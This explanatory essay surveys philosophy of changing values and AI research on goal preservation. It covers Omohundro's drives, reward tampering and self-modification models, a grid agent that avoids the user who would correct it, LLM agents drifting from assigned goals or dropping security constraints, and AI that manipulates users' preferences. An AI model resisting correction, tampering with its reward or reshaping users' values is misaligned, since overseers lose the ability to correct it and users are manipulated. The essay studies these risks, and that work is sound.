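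This explains the difference between the two prisoners well, but it may accept too many preferences. A prisoner could knowingly train himself out of wanting freedom because the desire was painful. His new preference would not depend on covert influence, but it would still be a poor reason to refuse him release, though it may be a good reason to let him keep the routine he has come to like. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would wholly disregard preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances.

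In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) distinguishes replacing a value, adding one and refining one. For example, someone who has understood honesty as not saying false things refines that value when they come to include not misleading people with true statements. Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, regardless of which kind of change it was or whether the new value is a good one.

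In her example, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, so he keeps going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference between them must lie in how they acquired it.

Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some changes that many people would welcome, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button. It is also hard to apply to ordinary life, since small children do not direct their own education and nobody can stop becoming a parent halfway through. She regards the account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

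People who direct their own reflection can also end up with values they would not have wanted. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who reads it can stop at any time, but by the last page she is an egoist and believes the book helped her see more clearly. Her earlier self would have called it brainwashing. The fact that she chose to keep reading doesn't settle which of them is right.

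Carlsmith considers another test, under which a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked with any message. A cult that could make people love anything would fail. But people become attached to their home towns and families in much the same way, and would have become attached to others if they had grown up elsewhere. The egoist novel passes because it persuades only through its content.

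### Deferring to future values

If there are facts about what is valuable, a person's values can improve the way her beliefs can, by getting closer to the truth. Pettigrew examines the view that a person's utility for something is her best estimate of its objective value. On this view, a later self who knows more is a kind of expert, and it seems natural to defer to her.

Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle for beliefs, a person's present confidence in a claim should equal the average of the levels of confidence she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident today.

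Pettigrew applies the principle to Effie, who is 20 and indifferent about joining the army. She thinks the objective value of an army career is equally likely to be 9 or 1, so she values enlisting at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. She expects that by 30 she will be 90% confident in one of these figures, but she has no idea which. If she becomes confident in 9, she will value enlisting at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, and if she becomes confident in 1, she will value it at 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The average of 8.2 and 1.8 is 5, so her present estimate already takes her possible future ones into account.

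Unlike Effie, who expects to change her mind but can't predict in which direction, Fernando expects to move from favouring charity to favouring his children. The Reflection Principle therefore implies that he should favour his children now. Pettigrew rejects this conclusion and compares Fernando to a man who has just taken magic mushrooms. In ten minutes the man will be highly confident that he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. Deferring to a later self makes sense only if that self is better informed, and neither man expects to be better informed later.

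A weaker principle would require deference only to later opinions that are rational and that develop rationally from present ones. It handles the mushroom case but not the case of Fernando's partner, Franklin, who prefers giving to health charities and expects to prefer education charities by the time he retires. He sees nothing irrational in either preference or in the change, yet he is not required to switch now. The same can happen with beliefs. Suppose the evidence justifies any confidence from 44% to 47% that the stock market will crash. Someone who is 45% confident may know that she will drift to 46% without learning anything, but she makes no mistake by staying at 45% for now.

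How much you should defer to your later opinion depends on what it indicates about the truth. Pettigrew borrows an example in which ten people with the same evidence judge a claim. Nine always reach the right answer and one gets it wrong, but nobody can predict which one. You judge the claim to be true, so you are 90% confident. If you then ask one of the others at random and she disagrees, your confidence should fall to 50%, because one of you is wrong and it is equally likely to be either. If she agrees, it should rise to 100%, because you must both be in the majority. If you had simply adopted her opinion, your confidence would have been 10% in the first case and 90% in the second. The same calculation applies if the other nine are your future selves.

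The music student can also predict the direction of her change, but this doesn't show that she is drifting. If she trusts the course to reveal how good the music is, she should already believe it is good, and she may well. She still lacks the emotional response, which she can't acquire just by revising her estimate of the music's value. A predictable change in a person's beliefs about value is therefore a warning sign, but a predictable change in her feelings may only bring them into line with what she already believes.

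Deferring to a later self as an expert on value also assumes that objective values exist for her to know. Pettigrew thinks that solving every case this way would require an extreme and implausible version of that assumption. Without objective values, a later self can still know more about jobs, charities or music, but it is unclear what it would mean for her to know more about what ultimately matters.

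### What an idealised self would want

Some philosophers try to explain how people can be mistaken about value, without appealing to objective values, by asking what a person would want under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version of this idea as the goal for a very powerful AI. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, and in that sense he already wants box B.

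Yudkowsky extends the reasoning to what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together. Imagine that Fred plans to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but actually out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That person would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants in the extrapolated sense.

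"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" names three things that make an extrapolation of someone's wishes less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when he won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self. As these increase, an AI acting on the extrapolation should become reluctant to pursue a wish much sooner than it becomes reluctant to heed a warning. Suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody now can understand. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

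An idealised convert who understood how the cult had influenced him would probably reject its leader. The prisoner is harder to judge. If his idealised self knows everything about his situation, including that he will never leave, it may advise him to stop wanting freedom. If idealising him includes imagining him without the pressures of prison, it will probably want to be free. We can't decide which of these two selves to consult by adding more information.

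Carlsmith argues that idealised reflection can end in different places depending on the order in which a person learns things. Suppose a woman will read both the egoist novel and an aid worker's memoir. If she reads the novel first, she may see the memoir as a story of self-deception. If she reads the memoir first, she may see the novel as an excuse for selfishness. She ends up with the same information either way but different values, and neither order is obviously right. Ammann makes a similar point about children. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist or to support a strong state that keeps the peace by force, so the child's values need not already determine which view the adult will hold.

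One could let people choose their own method of reflection, as Yudkowsky does when he says we should extrapolate their wishes in the way they wish. Carlsmith replies that people's present wishes about this may conflict or be mistaken. Appealing to what they would wish after reflection is circular, because we would first have to decide how they should reflect. A sufficiently enhanced self might also be incomprehensible. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy who wants to fill the world with intricate machines and can't explain why. He is unsure whether to trust this being over his own liking for happy puppies.

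Yudkowsky's idea of spread partly answers the objection about order. If the order of reading changes the result, the extrapolation has high spread, and the AI should leave the decision open. This is a sensible way to avoid harm, but it doesn't determine whether the egoist or the altruist has better values. Idealised selves may still agree on some things. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible version of himself would want to spend his resources on eating bricks, so he can safely treat that as a mistake. Where idealised selves disagree, he regards them as possible advisers and thinks a person has to decide for herself which to listen to.

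Yudkowsky also thinks a friend should not act on what Fred would want beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere with others for their own good.

### Telling moral change from noise

These standards are hard to apply when we can see only a person's choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this problem by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. The descriptions covered eight features, including number of dependent children, expected years of life gained, past drinking and time on the waiting list.

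The researchers recruited 1,410 people for five sessions over up to two weeks. They analysed the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. On these pairs, people departed from their usual answer an average of 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Answers varied more among people who took more features into account, and somewhat more among those who took longer to decide.

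To detect changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for thousands of new pairs. Agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, with a weak but statistically significant correlation of −0.12. The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures.

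| | Steadier models | Less steady models |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 | 49 |
| Less steady answers | 55 | 153 |

The table shows that people whose answers varied more also tended to have less steady models. It doesn't show that half the participants changed their moral views, because a split at the median puts about half of any group on each side.

People with steadier answers gradually relied on fewer features, while the 153 people who were less steady on both measures kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave to each. The steadier group may have worked out which features mattered most to them, in which case an AI system meant to follow their views should use their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the full descriptions, in which case the system should use their earlier answers.

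Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the answers. When a model learned from 80% of one person's answers and predicted the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less steady on both measures than for the 147 who were steadier on both. The error rate for those 153 people was also 11 points higher than for people who were less steady on only one measure. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained on half of everyone's answers together, had a smaller gap of 5 points between the steadiest and least steady groups, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group.

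Random answers would also be hard to predict, so these gaps don't show that anyone's values changed. A better sign of change is that predictions for the least steady group got worse over time, which happened with models trained on three of the four sessions tested. If people's answers had been equally random throughout, the error rate should have stayed roughly constant. But predictions would also have got worse if people had answered more carelessly from one session to the next.

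The study lasted only days, and its participants were laypeople making choices with no real patients at stake, so it is weak evidence about how moral views develop over years or among doctors. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. They asked participants who finished all five sessions to describe how they had decided, but only at the end of the last session, so there were no earlier descriptions for comparison.

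## Why an agent would resist or allow changes to its own goals

Most people can't change their values at will, and they often notice a change only afterwards. A computer program that can edit its own code could replace its goals in a single step and might predict much of what would follow. Whether it would make or allow such a change depends on which goals it uses to judge the change.

### The argument for goal preservation

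In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He expects advanced systems of any design to have certain tendencies, which he calls drives, unless their designers counteract them, and one of these is to protect their own goals. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* attributes the same view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It describes an imaginary agent, Sia, who would probably not want her desires to change, whatever they were.

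The argument has three premises:

1. An agent chooses the option that it expects to serve its present goals best.
2. What the agent does later will depend on the goals it has then.
3. An agent with different goals will usually do less for the present ones, because the new goals compete for its time and resources.

An agent usually has reason to prevent changes to its goals, because keeping a goal is usually a good means of achieving it. This is true even if the agent doesn't value keeping its goals as an end in itself.

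Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he writes that the robot would resist a change that made it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Suppose it has time for 1,000 games a year and would divide them equally between chess and checkers after the change. The robot decides whether to allow the change using its present utility function, which counts only chess, so it values the change at 500 games and the status quo at 1,000. The new function would count 1,000 games either way, so the altered robot would not object to the change.

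The argument applies only to fundamental changes. If the robot learns that a different opening wins more often, it should start to prefer that opening, since this derived change serves the goal it already has.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, accepts that premise 3 sometimes fails and describes three exceptions. First, an agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment in which its stored utility function equals zero. Second, the function might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting a part it never expects to use. Third, an agent might gain by adding a desire for revenge. If it shows its rivals that it now wants to retaliate even when doing so would badly harm it, they have less reason to attack.

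*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds cases in which an agent accepts a change under pressure. A very poor system might agree to promote a marketer's products in return for payment. A system that has lost a war might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones to avoid destruction. An agent could also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals, as premise 1 requires, and finds that the change serves them.

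*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* instead challenges the idea that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, but once it abandons the goal, failing to pursue it is no longer neglect. This seems right for goals that lapse, as when a person gradually loses interest in chess. It is less convincing when the agent must act to bring about the change. When the robot approves the new program, it still cares only about chess, and refusing would serve that goal better.

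### Three ways of valuing the future

Premise 1 is an assumption about how an agent calculates, and designers could build agents that calculate differently. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three designs. In its model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and its utility function for the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor.

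A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. At time t, it maximises the expected value of

u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + γ²u_{t+3} + …

where each u is the score that the function in force after that step gives to events so far. The other two agents score every future step with the present function, u_t. They differ in how they predict their own behaviour. An ignorant agent assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself. A realistic agent predicts that its later actions will follow its later goals.

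Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that communicates through a text interface. The designer wants it to find good moves, but a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. Measured by the original utility function, the program earns an average of 0.6 per step if it plays well, and would earn 0.05 if it made the replacement and stopped trying to play well. Under the new function, a constant score of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

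| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of using the bug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Plays on |

Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent can reach the highest possible value, whatever its original goal, by adopting a utility function that rates every outcome at the maximum. An agent built to play chess would then value every move equally. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving maximum utility, which could make it hard to stop.

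They proved that, for ignorant agents, two plans that differ only in how the agent modifies itself have the same value. Such an agent doesn't want to change its goals, but it also has no reason to avoid changing them by accident. It resembles a naive chooser in this respect. One of the paper's examples of accidental self-modification is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

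The theorem about realistic agents supports Omohundro's argument. If the agent's first policy (its rule for choosing actions) is optimal by the realistic measure, any policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, but this is also true of ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, so a realistic agent can choose any of them without harming its original goal.

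Part of the result is that an agent does well by the standard it maximises, which Everitt and colleagues call nearly tautological. The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and how, and that nobody else can change its goals. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Omohundro describes a similar fault in a robot whose goal is to increase the number in an internal register of games won, which it could do without playing. He thinks designers can avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

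Goal preservation is also a problem if the original goal is wrong. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers want it to learn its values gradually by updating that function, it may modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

### Planning for a correction

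Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward. Another computer program usually calculates that reward, and the agent might influence the program. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) studied how an agent would treat this program if the user could still correct it.

One example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program at first mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent itself switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1.

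Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and only the final arrangement counts. A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, does best by setting the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 each and collecting all three objects, for a score of 3. The hedonistic agent behaves similarly.

Everitt and colleagues then consider agents that judge the future by their current reward rule, under which each rock is worth 1 and the diamond −1. Such an agent has no reason to set both rewards to +1, because under its current rule collecting everything is worth only 1, while collecting just the rocks is worth 2. If it plans for the user's correction, it predicts that it would then collect only the diamond, for a score of −1, so it avoids the user. If it plans as though its current rule will control all its future actions, it expects to score 2 whether or not it meets the user, so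 it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches.

An agent that doesn't plan for changes to its reward rule therefore accepts correction. In the 2016 paper, a similar disregard for changes was a fault because it exposed the agent to accidental damage. The two results are consistent, since an agent that is indifferent to all changes in its goals will accept both good and bad ones. Everitt and colleagues say the better design depends on whether protecting the reward rule from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

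An agent that ignores future corrections may also waste effort or make its new goal impossible to achieve. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then have to push them out again after the correction. It could also push the diamond into a corner while it is still pursuing rocks, and then be unable to get the diamond out once its goal changes.

The results assume that the reward rule is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the rule, an agent that plans for changes may want to alter the rule to convince them that it will cooperate, much as Omohundro's agent adds a desire for revenge to deter attackers.

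Another design avoids the conflict by treating the user's real wishes as fixed but unknown. The agent tries to satisfy those wishes and uses corrections as evidence about them. A correction then produces only a derived change, because the agent's underlying goal stays the same. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user's square as soon as possible. But it might also seek information in ways the user would hate, such as a forceful interrogation. And if its assumptions about how users express their wishes are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

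### Drift in small steps

An agent can judge every change by its present goals and still end up with very different ones. In Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to murder. This "99%-Gandhi" might behave almost exactly like the original, so taking the pill seems to do little harm. Suppose each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is up to 5% more murderous than himself. The original takes five pills and intends to stop. The 95% Gandhi is then comfortable with 90%, and takes five more. This continues until he goes on a killing spree.

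A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works. Call the person who has taken k pills self k, and suppose that he values ending with m pills at

2.5m − (m − k)²

The first term is the benefit of the money, and the second is the loss from ending up with values unlike his own. To each self, one more pill is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, two more are worth 5 − 4 = 1, and three more are worth 7.5 − 9 = −1.5. If ten pills are on offer and each self considers only the next one, they take all ten. Self 0 values that outcome at 25 − 100 = −75. Self 10 values it at 25, because he already has the resulting values and so the second term is zero.

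A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards from the last pill. Self 9 would take it. Self 8 would take the ninth pill, knowing that the tenth would follow, because two more pills are worth 1 to him. Self 7 would stop, because continuing would mean three more pills. Since the sequence now ends at seven pills, the same reasoning implies that selves 4 and 1 would also stop. Self 0 can therefore take one pill and rely on self 1 to refuse the next.

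| Pills on offer | Points at which a self would stop | Pills taken | Value to self 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 1 |

Looking ahead prevents the disaster, but the right choice now depends on exactly how many offers will come, which an agent may not know. Self 1's restraint is also odd. He would like to take one more pill and then stop, but refuses only because he expects selves 2 and 3 to continue. If he mistakenly thought self 2 would stop, he would take the second pill.

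A stricter rule would treat the first pill as a decision to take them all. Gandhi would then refuse it and give up a gain of 1.5. Alexander instead suggests a fence, an arbitrary limit that Gandhi chooses in advance and commits to. In the model, the best fence is at one pill, however many are on offer. Self 0 could enforce it by giving a friend something worth more than 1.5, which the friend keeps if Gandhi takes a second pill, since no later self can gain more than 1.5 by continuing.

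The example is consistent with the theorem about realistic agents, which assumes that what an agent receives from the world doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption rules out payment for taking a pill. When someone offers to pay for changes, an agent can have good reason to accept a small one.

An agent's approval just before each change to its goals is a weak safeguard. Self 0 can approve of self 1, self 1 of self 2, and so on, even though self 0 would reject self 10. Whether the result counts as value drift depends on which earlier self judges it.

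### Goal drift in language-model agents

The agents in these models calculate what would happen if their goals changed. Language models may not do this, so researchers have tested how well they keep to a goal in practice. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a stock-trading simulation that Rauno Arike and colleagues had introduced in 2025. A model manages a fictional fund, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start, gives it a goal such as maximising profit. The model is then pressured, through news and messages from stakeholders, to reduce emissions instead, which requires different stocks.

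Menon and colleagues measured drift on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model has invested its whole budget, the score is the share in stocks that serve the wrong goal. When the goal is profit, a fund with 80% in profitable stocks and 20% in low-emission ones scores 0.2. They ran each stock-trading experiment ten times.

Arike and colleagues had found that several models drifted from their assigned goals. In new tests by Menon and colleagues, GPT-4o mini still drifted over 30 steps of pressure, but the newer models showed only small fluctuations. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally took it further. Versions that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the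 assigned goal. All the models continued the same transcript, so the results may depend partly on its details.

In another test, the model had instructions to reduce emissions for a fixed period as a means to an end, then return to maximising profit. GPT-4o mini again handled the early steps, and another model then took over. When the emissions phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and spent new money on profitable stocks, but failed to sell the low-emission stocks the fund already held.

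The researchers also had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its goal by editing the system prompt to require lower emissions. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The reasoning version of Claude, both GPT-5 models and the Gemini models usually switched to it.

Qwen may have kept the old goal by continuing whatever pattern was already in the transcript, without any plan to protect the goal. From the outside, this would look the same as the resistance that Omohundro predicted. It would also explain why Qwen copied another model's departure from its goal, which is the opposite of goal preservation.

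### When behaviour drifts but values may not

The coding agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tended to drop constraints that conflicted with security or privacy. They worked through 12 programming requests in random order, and the researchers ran each experiment ten times. The experiments tested constraints on both sides of three conflicts, with and without comments arguing against the constraint. These comments ranged from mild ones that resembled a colleague's advice to warnings of legal action.

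The clearest drift occurred when GPT-5 mini was told to reuse a stored login check to save time, while comments urged it to check again for security. It violated the instruction in none of the runs at first and in all of them by the ninth request. In another experiment, it was told to export user records with personal details intact. It almost always complied when there were no comments, and almost always disobeyed when comments appealed to privacy.

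The researchers mainly counted violations by searching the code for particular phrases. They also asked another AI model to look for violations that the agent had planned openly. The two methods agreed about GPT-5 mini's security checks. But when the instructions called for passwords written directly into the code and no comments argued against this, the phrase search showed increasing violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1, while the AI review did not show that they were deliberate. The agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction more often as they went on.

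Ambiguous instructions can have the same effect. In the trading simulation, GPT-5 mini sometimes drifted from its goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini if its instructions didn't say clearly that the whole budget, including existing stocks, had to serve that goal. With clearer instructions, it consistently kept to the goal, though its values may have been the same in both cases.

Following the system prompt in a simple conflict also does not predict whether a model will resist drift. Menon and colleagues gave models a profit goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message, with no other pressure. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen followed it the next most often, although it had readily inherited drift. The Gemini models and the standard version of Claude usually did not follow it, and may have treated the user's message as a legitimate new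 instruction.

A language model's trained parameters also normally stay the same during a run like these. Its behaviour changes because it receives more text, so it should behave as before in a new conversation without that text. This resembles satiation more than a lasting change of taste. To show that a model's values had drifted, researchers would need to find a change that persists across unrelated tasks and that misunderstanding, error or the recent transcript can't explain.

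### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Some experiments let models change the text that describes their goals. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and tools to rewrite it. In each round, a model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or declare that no further change was worthwhile. Stroganov gave the models no aim in one condition, asked them to make themselves happier in another, and asked them to create better versions of themselves in a third. Each model did three runs per condition, for a total of 54, usually with a limit of 20 rounds.

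Stroganov also tested whether some of the changes in the self-improvement runs made a difference. He generated answers to the same question with the old and new prompts, then had the model that wrote the prompts choose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which answer. He counted a preference only if it stayed the same when he reversed the order of the answers.

| Model | Runs that the model chose to end | Drafts it rejected | New prompt better / old better / no reliable difference |
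|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds without it stopping. The model described the change from version 49 to version 50 as a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly replaced adjectives and section titles. The test detected no change in the model's answers, even though its text kept changing.

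A prompt can also lose words without an obvious loss of the values behind them. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shortened prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, yet it performed as well as a 50-word version in more than 15 test scenarios. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had contained. Counting such words would therefore be a poor way to measure value drift.

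Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without having them rewrite a prompt. The values in each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. This suggests that the prompts mostly expressed dispositions from training. These results are weak evidence about goal preservation, because the models started with an empty prompt and rewriting it did not change their training.

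In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 agents work on a programming contest problem over 15 sessions. Each agent started with either short value statements based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values or one of two control texts. The openness statement favoured bold changes, while the conservation statement favoured proven methods. In some runs the values stayed fixed, and in others the agent could revise them each session. The table shows average scores over ten runs.

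| Starting values | Fixed values | Values the agent could revise |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

When agents could revise their values, the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages fell from about 60,400 to 20,400. The fall for openness and the rise for conservation were both statistically significant. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that most revised statements had become highly specific to the task and that statements tended to grow to several times their original length.

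These agents did not protect the values they had received. But they also had a score to improve, and an agent that treats its value statement as advice on improving the score has good reason to rewrite it when the advice seems poor, which would be a derived change. The agents sometimes misjudged what would help, since those that started with openness did worse when they could revise it. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the revised statements would affect work on other tasks. Such an effect would be better evidence of a lasting change in values.

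Other researchers have reported a case closer to Omohundro's prediction, in which a language model acted during training to keep its existing preferences.

### Fear of AI values and fear of change

The argument for goal preservation also applies to people. If we judge the future by our present values, we will usually think worse of a future with different values, whether AI systems or our own descendants bring it about. The economist Robin Hanson suspects that this explains much of the concern about AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he points out that people demand strong guarantees about future systems whose structure and uses they hardly know. He attributes their fear partly to prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and partly to "simply fear of change, inflamed by our ignorance".

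In a related blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson challenges people who think AI systems will share our values far less than our descendants will. He argues that they must believe human descendants would be much less likely than AI systems to kill earlier generations, even if culture began to change much faster, and he asks how sure they are of that.

A reader replied to the post that he and many of his friends generally welcome new technology, but fear that a superhuman AI could end the human race, much as humans have eliminated many less intelligent species. This is a good answer to the charge that they fear change itself. Someone can expect to dislike her grandchildren's music, religion and politics and still distinguish that from her grandchildren killing her. Extinction would be bad by the standards of nearly everyone alive and probably by those of the descendants who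 would otherwise have existed.

Hanson could also be right about human descendants without making AI safer. If human values were likely to drift until the future contained nothing we would recognise as good, we would have reason to worry about that too. His comparison works better against people who object to AI successors only because their values would differ from ours. To be consistent, those people should object equally to human descendants whose values had changed as much and in the same way.

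## AI systems that serve people whose preferences change

An AI system whose own goals never change still has to deal with any changes in the values of the people it serves. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

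What the assistant should do seems to depend on why Alice changed her mind, but her message could be the same whatever the reason. If she is tired and hungry and will regret the meal tomorrow, her original request works like the ropes that held Odysseus. If she has decided for good that she would rather enjoy her food than live longer, she is more like the Russian nobleman, and the assistant would be holding her to values she no longer has if it refused. Or her doctor may have told her that the diagnosis was wrong, in which case even the earlier Alice would want her to have the meal.

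The assistant can affect what Alice wants, whereas Odysseus's crew could only follow or ignore his orders. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats fast food and feels content. She approves of the assistant's influence, although it would have horrified her when she made her first request.

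### A model in which the reward can change

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step and stays the same throughout.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

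- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of cognitive states, θ, each covering whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions, a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next s and θ, given the present s and θ and the AI's action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

Because the transition rule covers θ as well as s, the AI can change how the person evaluates its actions. Each R_θ scores every possible step, including those taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. The Alice who worries about her health, for example, has a view about the fast food she would eat after she stopped worrying. Adding θ to the model doesn't determine which R_θ should count. The choice doesn't matter if one plan is best by every R_θ the person could come to have. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the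 problem normatively ambiguous.

In the main example, an AI system can either do nothing at each step or show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it later does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. The table shows how Bob scores each action.

| Bob's values | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
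| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob's original values imply that the AI should never show him conspiracy theories, and his new values imply that it always should, whether or not he believes them at the time.

Suppose the AI maximises Bob's satisfaction moment by moment, scoring each step by the values he has at that step. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob still has his original values, and each later one scores +100.

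| Number of steps | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it influences him at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the AI does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that some recommender systems, which choose content for users, have a similar incentive. When developers train such a system by reinforcement learning on clicks, each click reflects the user's outlook at the time.

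One could object that if Bob really hated the prospect, he would have scored the first act of influence far below −100, and even lower if the influence would last for years. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob's conspiracy-theorist self could then raise his own scores, and neither self would ever have a reason to stop.

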